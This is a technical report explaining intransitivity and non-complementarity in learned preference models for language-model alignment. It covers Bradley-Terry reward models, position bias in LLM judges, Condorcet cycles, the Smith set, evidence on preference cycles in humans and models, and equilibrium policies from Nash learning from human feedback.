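# Intransitivity and non-complementarity in learned preference models, and the policies they lead to

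## What are complementarity, intransitivity and equilibrium in a preference model?

A preference model is a machine-learning model that estimates which of two texts people would prefer. Developers of large language models use these estimates in alignment, the stage of training that fits a model's behaviour to what people want. Intransitivity and non-complementarity are two ways the estimates can depart from an ordinary ranking. Preferences are intransitive when they run in a circle, as when most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model is non-complementary when its probability for A over B and its probability for B over A do not add up to one. Both properties matter most for a family of training methods called Nash learning from human feedback, which treat the estimates as payoffs in a two-player game and train the language model towards the game's equilibrium. The ideas come partly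 from game theory and partly from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

### Training from comparisons

A language model answers a prompt by sampling a response from a probability distribution, called its policy and written π. Alignment changes the policy, which requires some measure of which responses are good. People find it hard to write down such a measure but fairly easy to say which of two answers they prefer, so the usual method starts from comparisons, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Annotators read a prompt with two responses, y and y', and mark the one they prefer. Their marks are samples of the preference probability P(y ≻ y'), the share of people who prefer y to y' for that prompt. Everything below concerns one prompt at a time.

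The next step turns comparisons into scores. A reward model is a learned function r that gives each response a single number. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y ≻ y') = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y')))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(y)) turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(r(y') − r(y))), the logistic function of r(y) − r(y'). Equal scores give a probability of one half. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses scored 0, log 2 and log 9. The second beats the first with probability 2/3, the third beats the first with probability 9/10, and the third beats the second with probability 9/11. Training adjusts r to make the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

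A further round of training then adjusts the policy to maximise the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this round. A coefficient τ sets the size of the penalty. If nothing else constrains the policy, the best one multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales. For the three scores above and a reference policy that treats the responses as equally likely, the top response has probability 9/12 (75%) when τ = 1 and 94% when τ = 1/2. As τ shrinks further, the policy produces that response almost every time.

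The Bradley-Terry formula cannot fit even some simple preference data. Suppose 90% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 10% rank them in reverse. Every pair then splits 90 to 10. Under the formula, odds multiply, so odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and 9 to 1 for B over C imply 81 to 1 for A over C, not the observed 9 to 1. No set of scores can therefore reproduce all three splits. If training samples every pair equally often, the best fit puts A over B at 84% and A over C at 96%. It preserves only each response's average win rate against the others, which social choice theorists call the Borda score. Halpern and colleagues show that a reward model with unlimited data and complete freedom in its scores ranks responses by their Borda scores.

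### Reading two responses together

A pairwise preference model takes the prompt and both responses as input and estimates P(y ≻ y') directly, instead of computing it from separate scores. One way to build such a model, described by Munos and colleagues, is to prompt a language model to say which of two answers it would choose, then fine-tune it on human comparisons with supervised learning. If learning were perfect, the output for each pair would equal the share of people who prefer the first response, regardless of the mix of responses in the training data, whereas a reward model's scores generally shift with that mix.

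Learned models estimate human preferences imperfectly, so the human share and the model's estimate need different symbols. P(y ≻ y') is the share of people who prefer y to y', and M(y, y') is the output of a learned model given y first and y' second.

### Complementarity

The human share satisfies a simple identity. Everyone who does not prefer y to y' prefers y' to y, once each undecided person counts as half a vote for either side. Hence, for every pair,

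P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1

Complementarity means that P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1. Papers also call it antisymmetry, reciprocity or order consistency. Setting y' equal to y gives P(y ≻ y) = 1/2, so a response ties with itself. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes both equations in its definition of human preference. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for measuring the uncertainty of reward models, concludes from complementarity that swapping the two responses in a comparison and reversing the label gives the same piece of data.

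A learned model may not satisfy this identity, because nothing in a neural network that reads two texts in sequence forces M(y, y') and M(y', y) to sum to one. The most common cause of failure is position bias, a change in the verdict that comes only from the order of the two responses. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one pairwise model, RRM-7B, had an accuracy of 75.8% with the responses in one order and 29.6% in the other on the same benchmark. Reversing the order must therefore have changed the verdict on at least 46 of every 100 pairs. The gap was larger on *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge formal mathematical proofs, where DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B picked the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% of the time when it came second. GPT-4o was biased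 towards the second proof instead.

A model can violate complementarity even when its verdict is the same in both orders. If M(A, B) = 0.9 and M(B, A) = 0.3, the model favours A either way, so a test that counts verdicts would miss the violation, but the two outputs sum to 1.2 instead of 1. This matters because training uses the outputs themselves as payoffs, not just the verdicts. Munos and colleagues assume complementarity in their theory, but Shi and colleagues reply that several preference models in use, including the one from the Munos paper, do not guarantee it.

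### Cycles

A response y beats another response y' when more than half of people prefer y, that is, when P(y ≻ y') > 1/2. Preferences are transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. They are intransitive if they contain a cycle, a chain of majority preferences that returns to its start. The smallest example has three voters and three responses, such as a brief answer A, a thorough answer B and a friendly answer C.

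| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose voter 1 ranks three responses A > B > C, voter 2 ranks them B > C > A, and voter 3 ranks them C > A > B. A two-to-one majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, although each voter's own ranking is transitive. This paradox is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in the eighteenth century. It also appears in a whole population if a third of people hold each ranking.

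No reward model can represent such preferences, since the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves the converse, that if no pair ties and there is no cycle, some assignment of scores agrees with every majority preference. It also shows that, without ties, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so a search for cycles only needs to check triples. A Bradley-Terry model fit to the three voters gives A, B and C the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair, although the true split is two to one. The evidence on how often real preferences contain cycles is mixed.

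### Two independent properties

Complementarity concerns one pair of responses shown in both orders, while transitivity concerns three or more responses. A model can have either property without the other, as four examples show. In each cell, an entry such as "A–B 0.60 / 0.40" means M(A, B) = 0.60 and M(B, A) = 0.40.

| | No cycle | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| **Complementary** | A–B 0.60 / 0.40; B–C 0.60 / 0.40; A–C 0.70 / 0.30 | A–B 0.60 / 0.40; B–C 0.60 / 0.40; A–C 0.30 / 0.70 |
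| **Not complementary** | A–B 0.65 / 0.45; B–C 0.65 / 0.45; A–C 0.75 / 0.35 | A–B 0.65 / 0.45; B–C 0.65 / 0.45; A–C 0.35 / 0.75 |

The lower row adds a bonus of 0.05 for whichever response comes first. Each pair of outputs then sums to 1.10, but the preferred response in each pair stays the same, so the ranking on the left and the cycle on the right both remain.

Non-complementarity and intransitivity tend to occur together in measurements. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a study of language models as judges of text, ran every comparison in both orders and counted non-transitive triples. Across judges, the rates of order-dependent and non-transitive verdicts had a correlation of 0.928. The study attributes both largely to indecision on close pairs. A judge that wavers between two similar texts will reverse some verdicts when the order changes, and wavering also produces cycles. Indecision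 does little to explain cycles like the one among the three voters, whose majorities are clear and stable.

Raising the bonus in the lower-left cell from 0.05 to 0.25 changes the outputs to 0.85 / 0.65 for A–B, 0.85 / 0.65 for B–C and 0.95 / 0.55 for A–C. All six exceed one half, so under the model A would beat B and B would beat A. This cannot happen among people, so "beats" always refers to the human share P.

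### The preference game

Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score and works with pairwise probabilities throughout. It sets up a preference game between two players, each of whom chooses a policy. A response is a random draw from a policy, and the first player's payoff is the probability that a person prefers the first player's response to the second player's. In symbols, with a sum over all pairs of responses,

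P(π ≻ π') = Σ π(y) π'(y') P(y ≻ y')

The first player wants this number high and the second wants it low. Rock-paper-scissors has the same form if its three moves are treated as responses, with a win scoring 1, a loss 0 and a tie 1/2. A pure policy always plays one move, and a mixed policy gives positive probability to more than one. A policy's worst-case payoff is the lowest payoff to which an opponent can hold it. To find it, we only need to check the opponent's pure policies, because the payoff against a mixed policy is an average of the payoffs against pure ones.

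| First player's policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rock or paper, half the time each | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Each move a third of the time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors both players mix the three moves equally. In any game where one side's gain is the other side's loss, the first player's policy in an equilibrium is also a policy with the highest possible worst-case payoff. This is the equilibrium policy, and it is the target of training:

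π* = a policy π that maximises the minimum over π' of P(π ≻ π')

The three voters define the same game, but with payoffs of 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 1 and 0. A language model that always gives answer A has a worst-case payoff of 1/3, because an opponent that always gives C wins two times in three. A model that gives each answer a third of the time has an expected payoff of 1/2 against any opponent.

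Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that when a preference model is complementary, meaning the two probabilities for each pair sum to one, the two players' payoffs also sum to one and their positions are identical. The equilibrium policy then wins at least half the time against any other policy, though in a closely divided population almost half of people may still prefer the alternative. If the payoffs come from a non-complementary model M, one player may have an advantage, and the two players may have different best policies. Shi and colleagues use the first player's policy as the equilibrium policy, and so does the rest of this report.

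The equilibrium concept is older than language models and has several names. Halpern and colleagues call it the maximal lottery, and credit Kreweras with introducing it and Fishburn with developing it. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), which uses it to compare AI agents, also gives the name von Neumann winner. Some papers replace P(y ≻ y') with the margin P(y ≻ y') − P(y' ≻ y), which runs from −1 to 1. For complementary preferences, this rescales the payoffs without changing the equilibrium. In practice, training also keeps the penalty for drifting from the reference policy and applies it to both players. Munos and colleagues show that the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium.

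Policies can form a loop even when the responses themselves are perfectly ordered. Munos and colleagues borrow an example from a well-known dice puzzle. The responses are the numbers 1 to 9, and everyone prefers the larger number. One policy draws evenly from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The equilibrium policy always gives 9. In what follows, a cycle always means a loop between responses.

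### The Condorcet winner and the Smith set

Add a fourth response, D, to the cycle of A, B and C. Let a third of the population hold each of the three rankings as before, and within each third let 60% of people place D last and 40% place it first. The shares who prefer the row response to the column response are then:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
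| **C** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| **D** | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/2 |

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats each of the others head-to-head. This population has none, since A loses to C, B loses to A, C loses to B, and D loses to all three. The Smith set, which extends the idea to such cases, is the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. In the table it is {A, B, C}, because each of the three beats D, and any one or two of them would leave out a response that beats a member. D is the first choice of 40% of people, against 20% for each of the others, but it lies outside the Smith set because membership depends only on head-to-head majorities.

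If the proportions are reversed, so that 60% place D first and 40% place it last, D beats each of the others by 3/5 to 2/5 and becomes the Condorcet winner. The Smith set shrinks to {D}. A, B and C still form a cycle, but it no longer affects the equilibrium, which is to give D every time. Liu and colleagues make the same point with a response that beats three others by only 53–47, 52–48 and 51–49. Whether the equilibrium policy is mixed therefore depends on whether a Condorcet winner exists, not on whether the preferences contain a cycle. If the split were 50–50, D would tie with each of the others, and much of the theory assumes that such ties do not occur.

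Without ties, any set of responses sorts into tiers in exactly one way. Each tier is either a single response or a group of responses that form a cycle, and every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one. The top tier is the Smith set. An alignment method is Condorcet consistent if it outputs the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. It is Smith consistent if its final policy outputs only members of the Smith set. Whether the preference game meets this stricter standard depends on complementarity.

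The Condorcet winner and the Smith set are properties of the human shares P, and a non-complementary model's outputs cannot determine them. With the position bonus of 0.25, each of A, B and C passes the test for a Condorcet winner on the model's outputs, although a population can have at most one. With an equally large bias towards the response shown second, no response would beat any other.

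## Do human and machine preferences contain cycles?

Three voters with rotated rankings produce a majority preference cycle, but this constructed example does not show how often such cycles occur. A cycle in a preference model's outputs can come from one person's circular choices, from a circular majority among people who each choose consistently, or from model errors that no person or group would make. The payoffs of the preference game do not record the source, so the equilibrium policy responds to a model error exactly as it responds to a real division of opinion.

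### One person's choices

The best-known evidence of circular preferences in individuals comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), in which people chose repeatedly between gambles in a series of five. The first gamble offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later one raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, ending with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Neighbouring gambles have almost the same chance of winning, so a person may take the larger prize. The chances differ clearly between the first and last gambles, so the same person may take the better chance. Someone who does both prefers each gamble to the next one and the last gamble to the first. Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder, in which a person chooses by one attribute unless the options are nearly equal on it, and then chooses by another. Tversky concluded that, under specified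 conditions, people show consistent and predictable intransitivity.

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so tests of transitivity use choice frequencies. Write p(A, B) for the share of occasions on which one person picks A over B. Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least one half, p(A, C) is too. A person whose choices break this rule has a cycle in the same sense as a population does, except that the majorities are taken over occasions instead of voters.

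That parallel gave Tversky's critics their main argument. Suppose a person always has some complete ranking in mind, but the ranking changes from one occasion to the next. Take the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Any single ranking makes either one or two of them true, never none and never all three. Averaging over any mixture of rankings therefore gives

1 ≤ p(A, B) + p(B, C) + p(C, A) ≤ 2

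*Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) states this condition, called the triangle inequality, and notes that Tversky's data satisfied it. With up to five options, choice frequencies fit some mixture of rankings if and only if every triple satisfies the condition. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies this test to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, using 15 choices for each of 10 pairs. As its title indicates, a person's choices can vary a lot without being intransitive.

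Choice frequencies can satisfy the triangle inequality and still violate weak stochastic transitivity. A person who holds each of the three rotated rankings a third of the time has p(A, B) = p(B, C) = p(C, A) = 2/3. These frequencies form a cycle, but they sum to 2, the most the triangle inequality allows, and the person never held a circular preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of humans and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of individual intransitivity was lacking. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that several attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment did not reproduce the intransitive pattern.

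Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, criticizes the mixture account for assuming a fresh random draw from the mixture for every choice. Birnbaum and Gutierrez instead assume that a person keeps the same preferences throughout a block of trials but sometimes makes errors in reporting them. The difference matters because overall frequencies can hide cycles. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in half of the blocks, and has the reverse preferences in the other half. Every frequency is then 1/2 and the sum is 1.5, well inside the limits, although the person's preferences were circular in every block. Detecting these cycles requires analyzing the whole pattern of answers within each block.

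Some researchers still defend Tversky's conclusion. Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* describes a review of six replications of the lottery task. The review fitted a model in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time, and found that many individuals predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity. This is compatible with the position of Regenwetter and colleagues, since a mixture of rankings can produce the same violations.

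Outside specially constructed gambles, cycles in individual people's preferences seem uncommon. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 university students compared motives in pairs, with ties allowed. Each triple of motives therefore had 27 possible answer patterns, 14 of them intransitive, so random answers would be intransitive about 52% of the time. The students' average rate was 4%. About 60% of them had no violations, while the least consistent student had a rate of 55%. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, a 2025 review, also describes violations as relatively scarce, but it relies on Regenwetter and colleagues for this claim, so it adds little independent support.

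### Disagreement between consistent people

Liu and colleagues assume that every labeller holds a strict ranking of all n responses to a prompt, so cycles can come only from disagreement between labellers. They then ask how likely a cycle is if each labeller's ranking is drawn uniformly at random from the n! possible rankings, an assumption social choice theorists call impartial culture.

With three labellers, it is possible to work out the answer by hand. Three responses have six rankings, so three labellers have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle requires the labellers to hold the three rotations of one ranking, one each. There are two such sets of rotations and six ways to hand out each set, so 12 of the 216 combinations are cyclic, or 1 in 18. Now divide n responses into separate groups of three. The groups are independent of one another, and each avoids a cycle with probability 17/18.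 Hence

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋

where ⌊n/3⌋ is n/3 rounded down. For n = 30 the bound is about 44%, and for n = 300 it is about 99.7%. The true probabilities are higher, because 30 responses contain 4,060 triples and the argument uses only ten of them.

The bound takes this form only for three labellers. Four labellers cannot produce a cycle of three responses, because each of the three majorities would need at least three votes, or nine in total, and four rankings can supply at most eight. A cycle of four responses is possible if some of the other pairs tie. Liu and colleagues use such cycles to prove a much weaker bound, 1 − (2303/2304)^⌊n/4⌋, which guarantees only about a 3% chance of a cycle for 300 responses. For five or more labellers, they prove that the chance of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as n grows, but they do not calculate the rate.

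Liu and colleagues acknowledge that random rankings describe real opinion poorly, since a correct answer and a nonsensical one would have equal chances of coming first. They therefore extend the theorem to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. A labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to weight, then picks each later choice from the remaining responses in the same way. If all the weights lie between fixed limits, the probability of a cycle still tends to one.

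However, when the weights differ, the guaranteed chance of a cycle grows very slowly with the number of responses. With three labellers and a largest weight twice the smallest, the proof guarantees at least a 0.7% chance of a cycle among 300 responses, and it needs about 29,000 responses to guarantee a 50% chance. With 101 labellers, the guaranteed chance is negligible for any number of responses that a language model could produce in practice.

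The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel is a noisy sample of the population. Under the Luce model, the share of a very large population that prefers y to y' is the weight of y divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, which allows no cycles. Where only a handful of people judge each pair, recorded majorities can therefore contain cycles that would disappear with more labellers. Under impartial culture, however, a triple still has about an 8.8% chance of being cyclic with very many voters, but the majorities approach an even split, so the cycle has almost no effect on payoffs.

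Elections show how often cycles occur in larger groups. Among 883 three-candidate contests extracted from the ranked ballots of 84 real elections, with 350 to 1,957 voters each, 0.7% contained a cycle. The rate was 0.4% in a similar analysis of American survey data from 1970 to 2004. A database of 189 ranked elections in the United States between 2004 and 2022 contains one cycle, in a 2021 Minneapolis council race. The margins in that race were narrow, as they were in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, where one candidate in the cycle beat another by 11,370 votes to 11,322. A compilation of 265 elections has a much higher rate of 9.4%, but researchers are more likely to write about an election that has a cycle.

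Majority preferences form cycles much less often in large electorates. Andrew Myers, who operates an online voting service, analysed 10,354 non-political votes held on it. Cycles occurred in 17% of the votes with at least 10 participants, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. In simulations that place voters and candidates at points in a space of opinions, cycles occurred in 5% of elections with 100 voters and 0.06% of those with 10,000. If voters and candidates all fall on a single left-right scale, majorities cannot form a cycle.

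These figures apply only partly to language models, which can give far more responses to a prompt than an election has candidates. If 0.7% of triples were cyclic, a set of 30 responses would contain about 28 cyclic triples on average. Some prompts would have many and others none, since responses to a factual question differ mainly in correctness, while responses to a request for advice may differ in length, tone and values. Many of the cycles would also be among mediocre responses, where they do not affect the equilibrium if a Condorcet winner exists.

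### Language models as judges

Many evaluations use a language model instead of human annotators to choose between responses, and researchers can test such a judge on thousands of triples of responses at little cost. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis et al., 2025) did so with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions. For each instruction, a judge compared every pair of responses from three language models.

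The researchers first made the judge's scores complementary by showing it each pair of responses in both orders, twice per order, and averaging the four results. This removed any direct advantage from appearing first. They then counted the instructions on which the averaged scores formed a cycle. Three pairwise comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge that guessed at random would produce cycles 25% of the time.

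| Gaps between the three models | Cycles, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Cycles, GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both gaps large | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Large gap, then small gap | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Small gap, then large gap | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Both gaps small | 8.45% | 20.87% |

GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often when the three models it compared were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely better than guessing, however large the gaps in quality were. Both judges are old, and the difference between them suggests their cycle rates will overstate the problem for stronger judges.

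Averaging over both orders makes the scores complementary, but it does not remove every effect of position bias. If a judge strongly favours whichever response comes first, the average is close to 0.5. Which side of 0.5 it falls on is then almost arbitrary, and arbitrary verdicts produce cycles. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the order of the responses changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. Compared with showing each pair once in a random order, averaging reduced cycles by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo but slightly increased them for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

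Xu and colleagues also looked at the instructions for which the order of the responses changed none of the three verdicts. Cycles were much rarer there, but GPT-4-Turbo still produced some, which position bias cannot explain. Changes to the prompt also suggest that position bias and cycles are separate problems, since asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

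Averaged over all instructions, the judge's preferences among 20 language models contained no cycles, but they did show a milder inconsistency. GPT-4-Turbo as a contestant won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, GPT-4-Turbo should then win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. The study's second measure, soft non-transitivity deviation, averages such gaps between predicted and observed win rates over the three pairs in a triple of models. It records any departure from the formula, even when the preferences contain no cycle, so a high value is not evidence of cycles. Even mild inconsistency affects rankings. When each of the 20 models in turn served as the fixed opponent for all the others, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

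Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured cycles in decisions about people instead of texts. Three small open models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, compared households seeking help with homelessness and patients arriving at an emergency department. The four groups ranged from 325 to 698 cases, and each model judged a random 40% of the pairs in each group. The study uses a coefficient of consistency, written ζ, which the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced in 1940:

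ζ = 1 − (number of cyclic triples) / (largest possible number of cyclic triples)

A judge without cycles scores ζ = 1. In a large group, at most about a quarter of all triples can be cyclic, so the share of cyclic triples is close to (1 − ζ)/4. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.93, which means roughly 2% to 5% of triples were cyclic. Each pair of cases was shown in only one order, chosen at random, so position bias may have caused some of these cycles.

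A judge with few cycles can still be unreliable. A program that ranked the cases at random and answered every comparison from that ranking would have a perfect ζ, but its ranking would change from run to run. Of the three models, Llama had the highest ζ on all four groups. Qwen had the lowest on three, but its rankings varied least between runs.

Pokharel and colleagues also argue that the cycles do not behave like ordinary noise. They prove that if items have evenly spaced scores and the judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the share of cyclic triples falls in proportion to 1/n² as the number of items, n, grows, because only close neighbours form cycles. In their data, the share stayed roughly constant as n increased. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they varied n by taking random subsets of the same cases. A random triple from a random subset is equivalent to a random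 triple from the full set, so the expected share would stay constant for any judge, including one that follows the Bradley-Terry formula. In the proof, new items extend the list at both ends instead of filling the gaps.

### Noise, disagreement or a mixture of orderings

Some researchers treat a judge's cycles as noise around a single true ranking, while others see them as real structure. *Pair Difficulty Matters* found indecision on close pairs, and Xu and colleagues found high rates of cycles among closely matched models. Both findings support the noise view. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) instead argues that cycles arise when a judge considers several features and different features decide different comparisons, much as prize and probability did in Tversky's gambles. It reports such cycles in data on elections, social choices and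 online games.

A small example from Duan and colleagues shows why the dispute is hard to resolve. Five players play eight match-ups. Six end 10–5, while player 1 loses to players 3 and 5 by 2–1, which creates two cycles. A model that allows no cycles gets both of these match-ups wrong but still predicts 64.6% of all games correctly, compared with 66.7% for a model that gets them right. Overall accuracy is therefore a weak test for cycles. But each cycle depends on a match-up of only three games. If player 1's true chance of beating player 3 were two in three, player 1 would still lose at least two of three games 26% of the time.

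Repeating the comparisons removes cycles that come from a few unlucky samples, but it cannot distinguish a stable circular preference from a mixture of orderings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose that a language model's cycles arise like those of the three voters, because the model contains several consistent orderings and each answer draws on one of them. They asked seven open models to choose between items in four sets of 50. Two tasks had correct answers (which of two cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life), while the other two asked which joke was funnier and whom a runaway car should hit. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in a set, with four wordings of the prompt, both orders of each pair and repeated samples.

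Chawla and colleagues tested models for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins. Any judge that gives each item one score, adds independent noise from the same distribution to every score and picks the higher total satisfies this condition. The researchers measured how far each model fell short of it on average, then simulated 1,000 data sets from a judge with one ordering to see how large a shortfall chance alone would cause. They rejected the single ordering in nearly all cases. They also rejected it when they analysed each prompt wording and each presentation order separately, so neither changes of wording nor position bias explains the result.

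A violation of strong stochastic transitivity need not be a cycle, and it does not show that the choices come from a mixture of orderings. Any such mixture must satisfy the triangle inequality, so a second test is whether the choice frequencies do. Five sets of frequencies show how the two tests differ.

| p(A, B), p(B, C), p(C, A) | Cycle | Strong stochastic transitivity | Sum | Could a mixture of orderings produce it? |
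|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.30 | No | Holds | 1.50 | Yes |
| 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 | No | Fails | 1.90 | Yes |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.70 | Yes | Fails | 1.90 | Yes |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 | No | Fails | 2.30 | No |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | Yes | Fails | 2.40 | No |

If the three frequencies sum to more than 2, neither a group of consistent people nor a mixture of consistent orderings can explain it. Careless answers can't explain it either, because they pull every frequency towards one half and the sum towards 1.5. Passing the test proves less, because of Birnbaum's objection.

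The test is valid only for complementary scores. For example, if a judge adds 0.05 to the score of whichever response comes first, M(A, B), M(B, C) and M(C, A) for the cycle in the third row become 0.65, 0.65 and 0.75, which sum to 2.05. Position bias alone makes the judge appear to have preferences that no population could hold. Averaging the scores from the two orders restores the sum to 1.90.

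Chawla and colleagues tested the mixture idea by prediction rather than with the triangle inequality. They fitted a mixture of up to five orderings to a language model's choices on some pairs, then predicted its choices on others. The mixture matched or outperformed a single Bradley-Terry ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. The estimated number of orderings varied widely. On moral dilemmas, it was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. High estimates deserve caution because the method recovered up to four orderings well in simulated data but was less reliable with five. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce a similar pattern, and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models.

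Human answers to the same moral dilemmas split into recognisable moral positions. An ordering that protects children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of comparisons, and one that protects doctors, executives and others of high status accounted for 26%. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, because the errors are systematic enough to fail the single-ordering test but do not represent anyone's view. A statistical test can therefore show that a model's inconsistencies have structure without showing that they reflect preferences worth preserving. Deleting cycles corrects mistakes when a question has a right answer, but on moral questions it risks discarding real disagreement.

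## Which reward and preference models satisfy complementarity?

A preference model M is complementary if M(y, y') + M(y', y) = 1. Much of the theory of the preference game assumes this condition, and the triangle inequality test gives misleading results when a judge's scores violate it. Whether a model is complementary depends mainly on its design. A model that scores each response separately is automatically complementary, while one that reads two responses in sequence is complementary only if training removes the influence of their order.

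### Models that score each response separately

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives y the probability σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ is the logistic function. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the difference and changes nothing else. For every number x,

σ(x) + σ(−x) = e^x / (e^x + 1) + 1 / (e^x + 1) = 1

so the two outputs always sum to one. The same proof covers any function F with F(x) + F(−x) = 1, such as the cumulative normal distribution in the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. It assumes nothing about the scores, so even an untrained reward model with random scores is complementary. The price of this guarantee is that score differences cannot represent a cycle.

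The proof fails once the order of the responses enters the formula. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, a method for combining many verdicts from language models with a few human labels, add an order effect b to the Bradley-Terry model, as statisticians have done since the 1970s for contests in which going first is an advantage:

M(y, y') = σ(r(y) − r(y') + b)

A positive b favours the response shown first. Reversing the order changes the output to σ(r(y') − r(y) + b). The score difference changes sign but b does not, so the two outputs sum to one only if b = 0.

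A language model can also grade each response separately. Comparing the grades, with ties counted as half a win for each side, gives complementary preferences, but these may not match the preferences that the same model expresses in direct comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often the two methods agree. When the answers came from models of very different ability, GPT-5-Chat's grades matched its direct comparisons 77.7% of the time. When all the answers came from one model, they matched 41.5% of the time, and no other judge did better. Coarse grades often tie on similar answers, which probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Even so, a developer who switches from comparisons to grades to remove order effects may end up with different preferences.

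### Models that read two responses together

Language models and most preference models are transformers, neural networks that use a mechanism called attention to combine information from all parts of a text. Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer also receives position embeddings, which are numbers that mark the place of each token (a word or piece of a word). When two responses swap places, nearly every token in them gets a different position, and the network performs a different calculation. Chat models also let each token draw only on earlier tokens, so the first response can affect how the network processes the second, but not the reverse.

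Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) describe an influential model of this kind in *LLM-BLENDER*. Their system collects answers to a prompt from several language models, ranks them, and merges the best ones into a new answer. The ranking component, PairRanker, takes the prompt and two candidate answers as one sequence, with a special token in front of each part. The tokens for the first and second candidates differ, so PairRanker can tell their order from both the tokens and the candidates' positions. Unlike in a chat model, every token can attend to every other token, including later ones.

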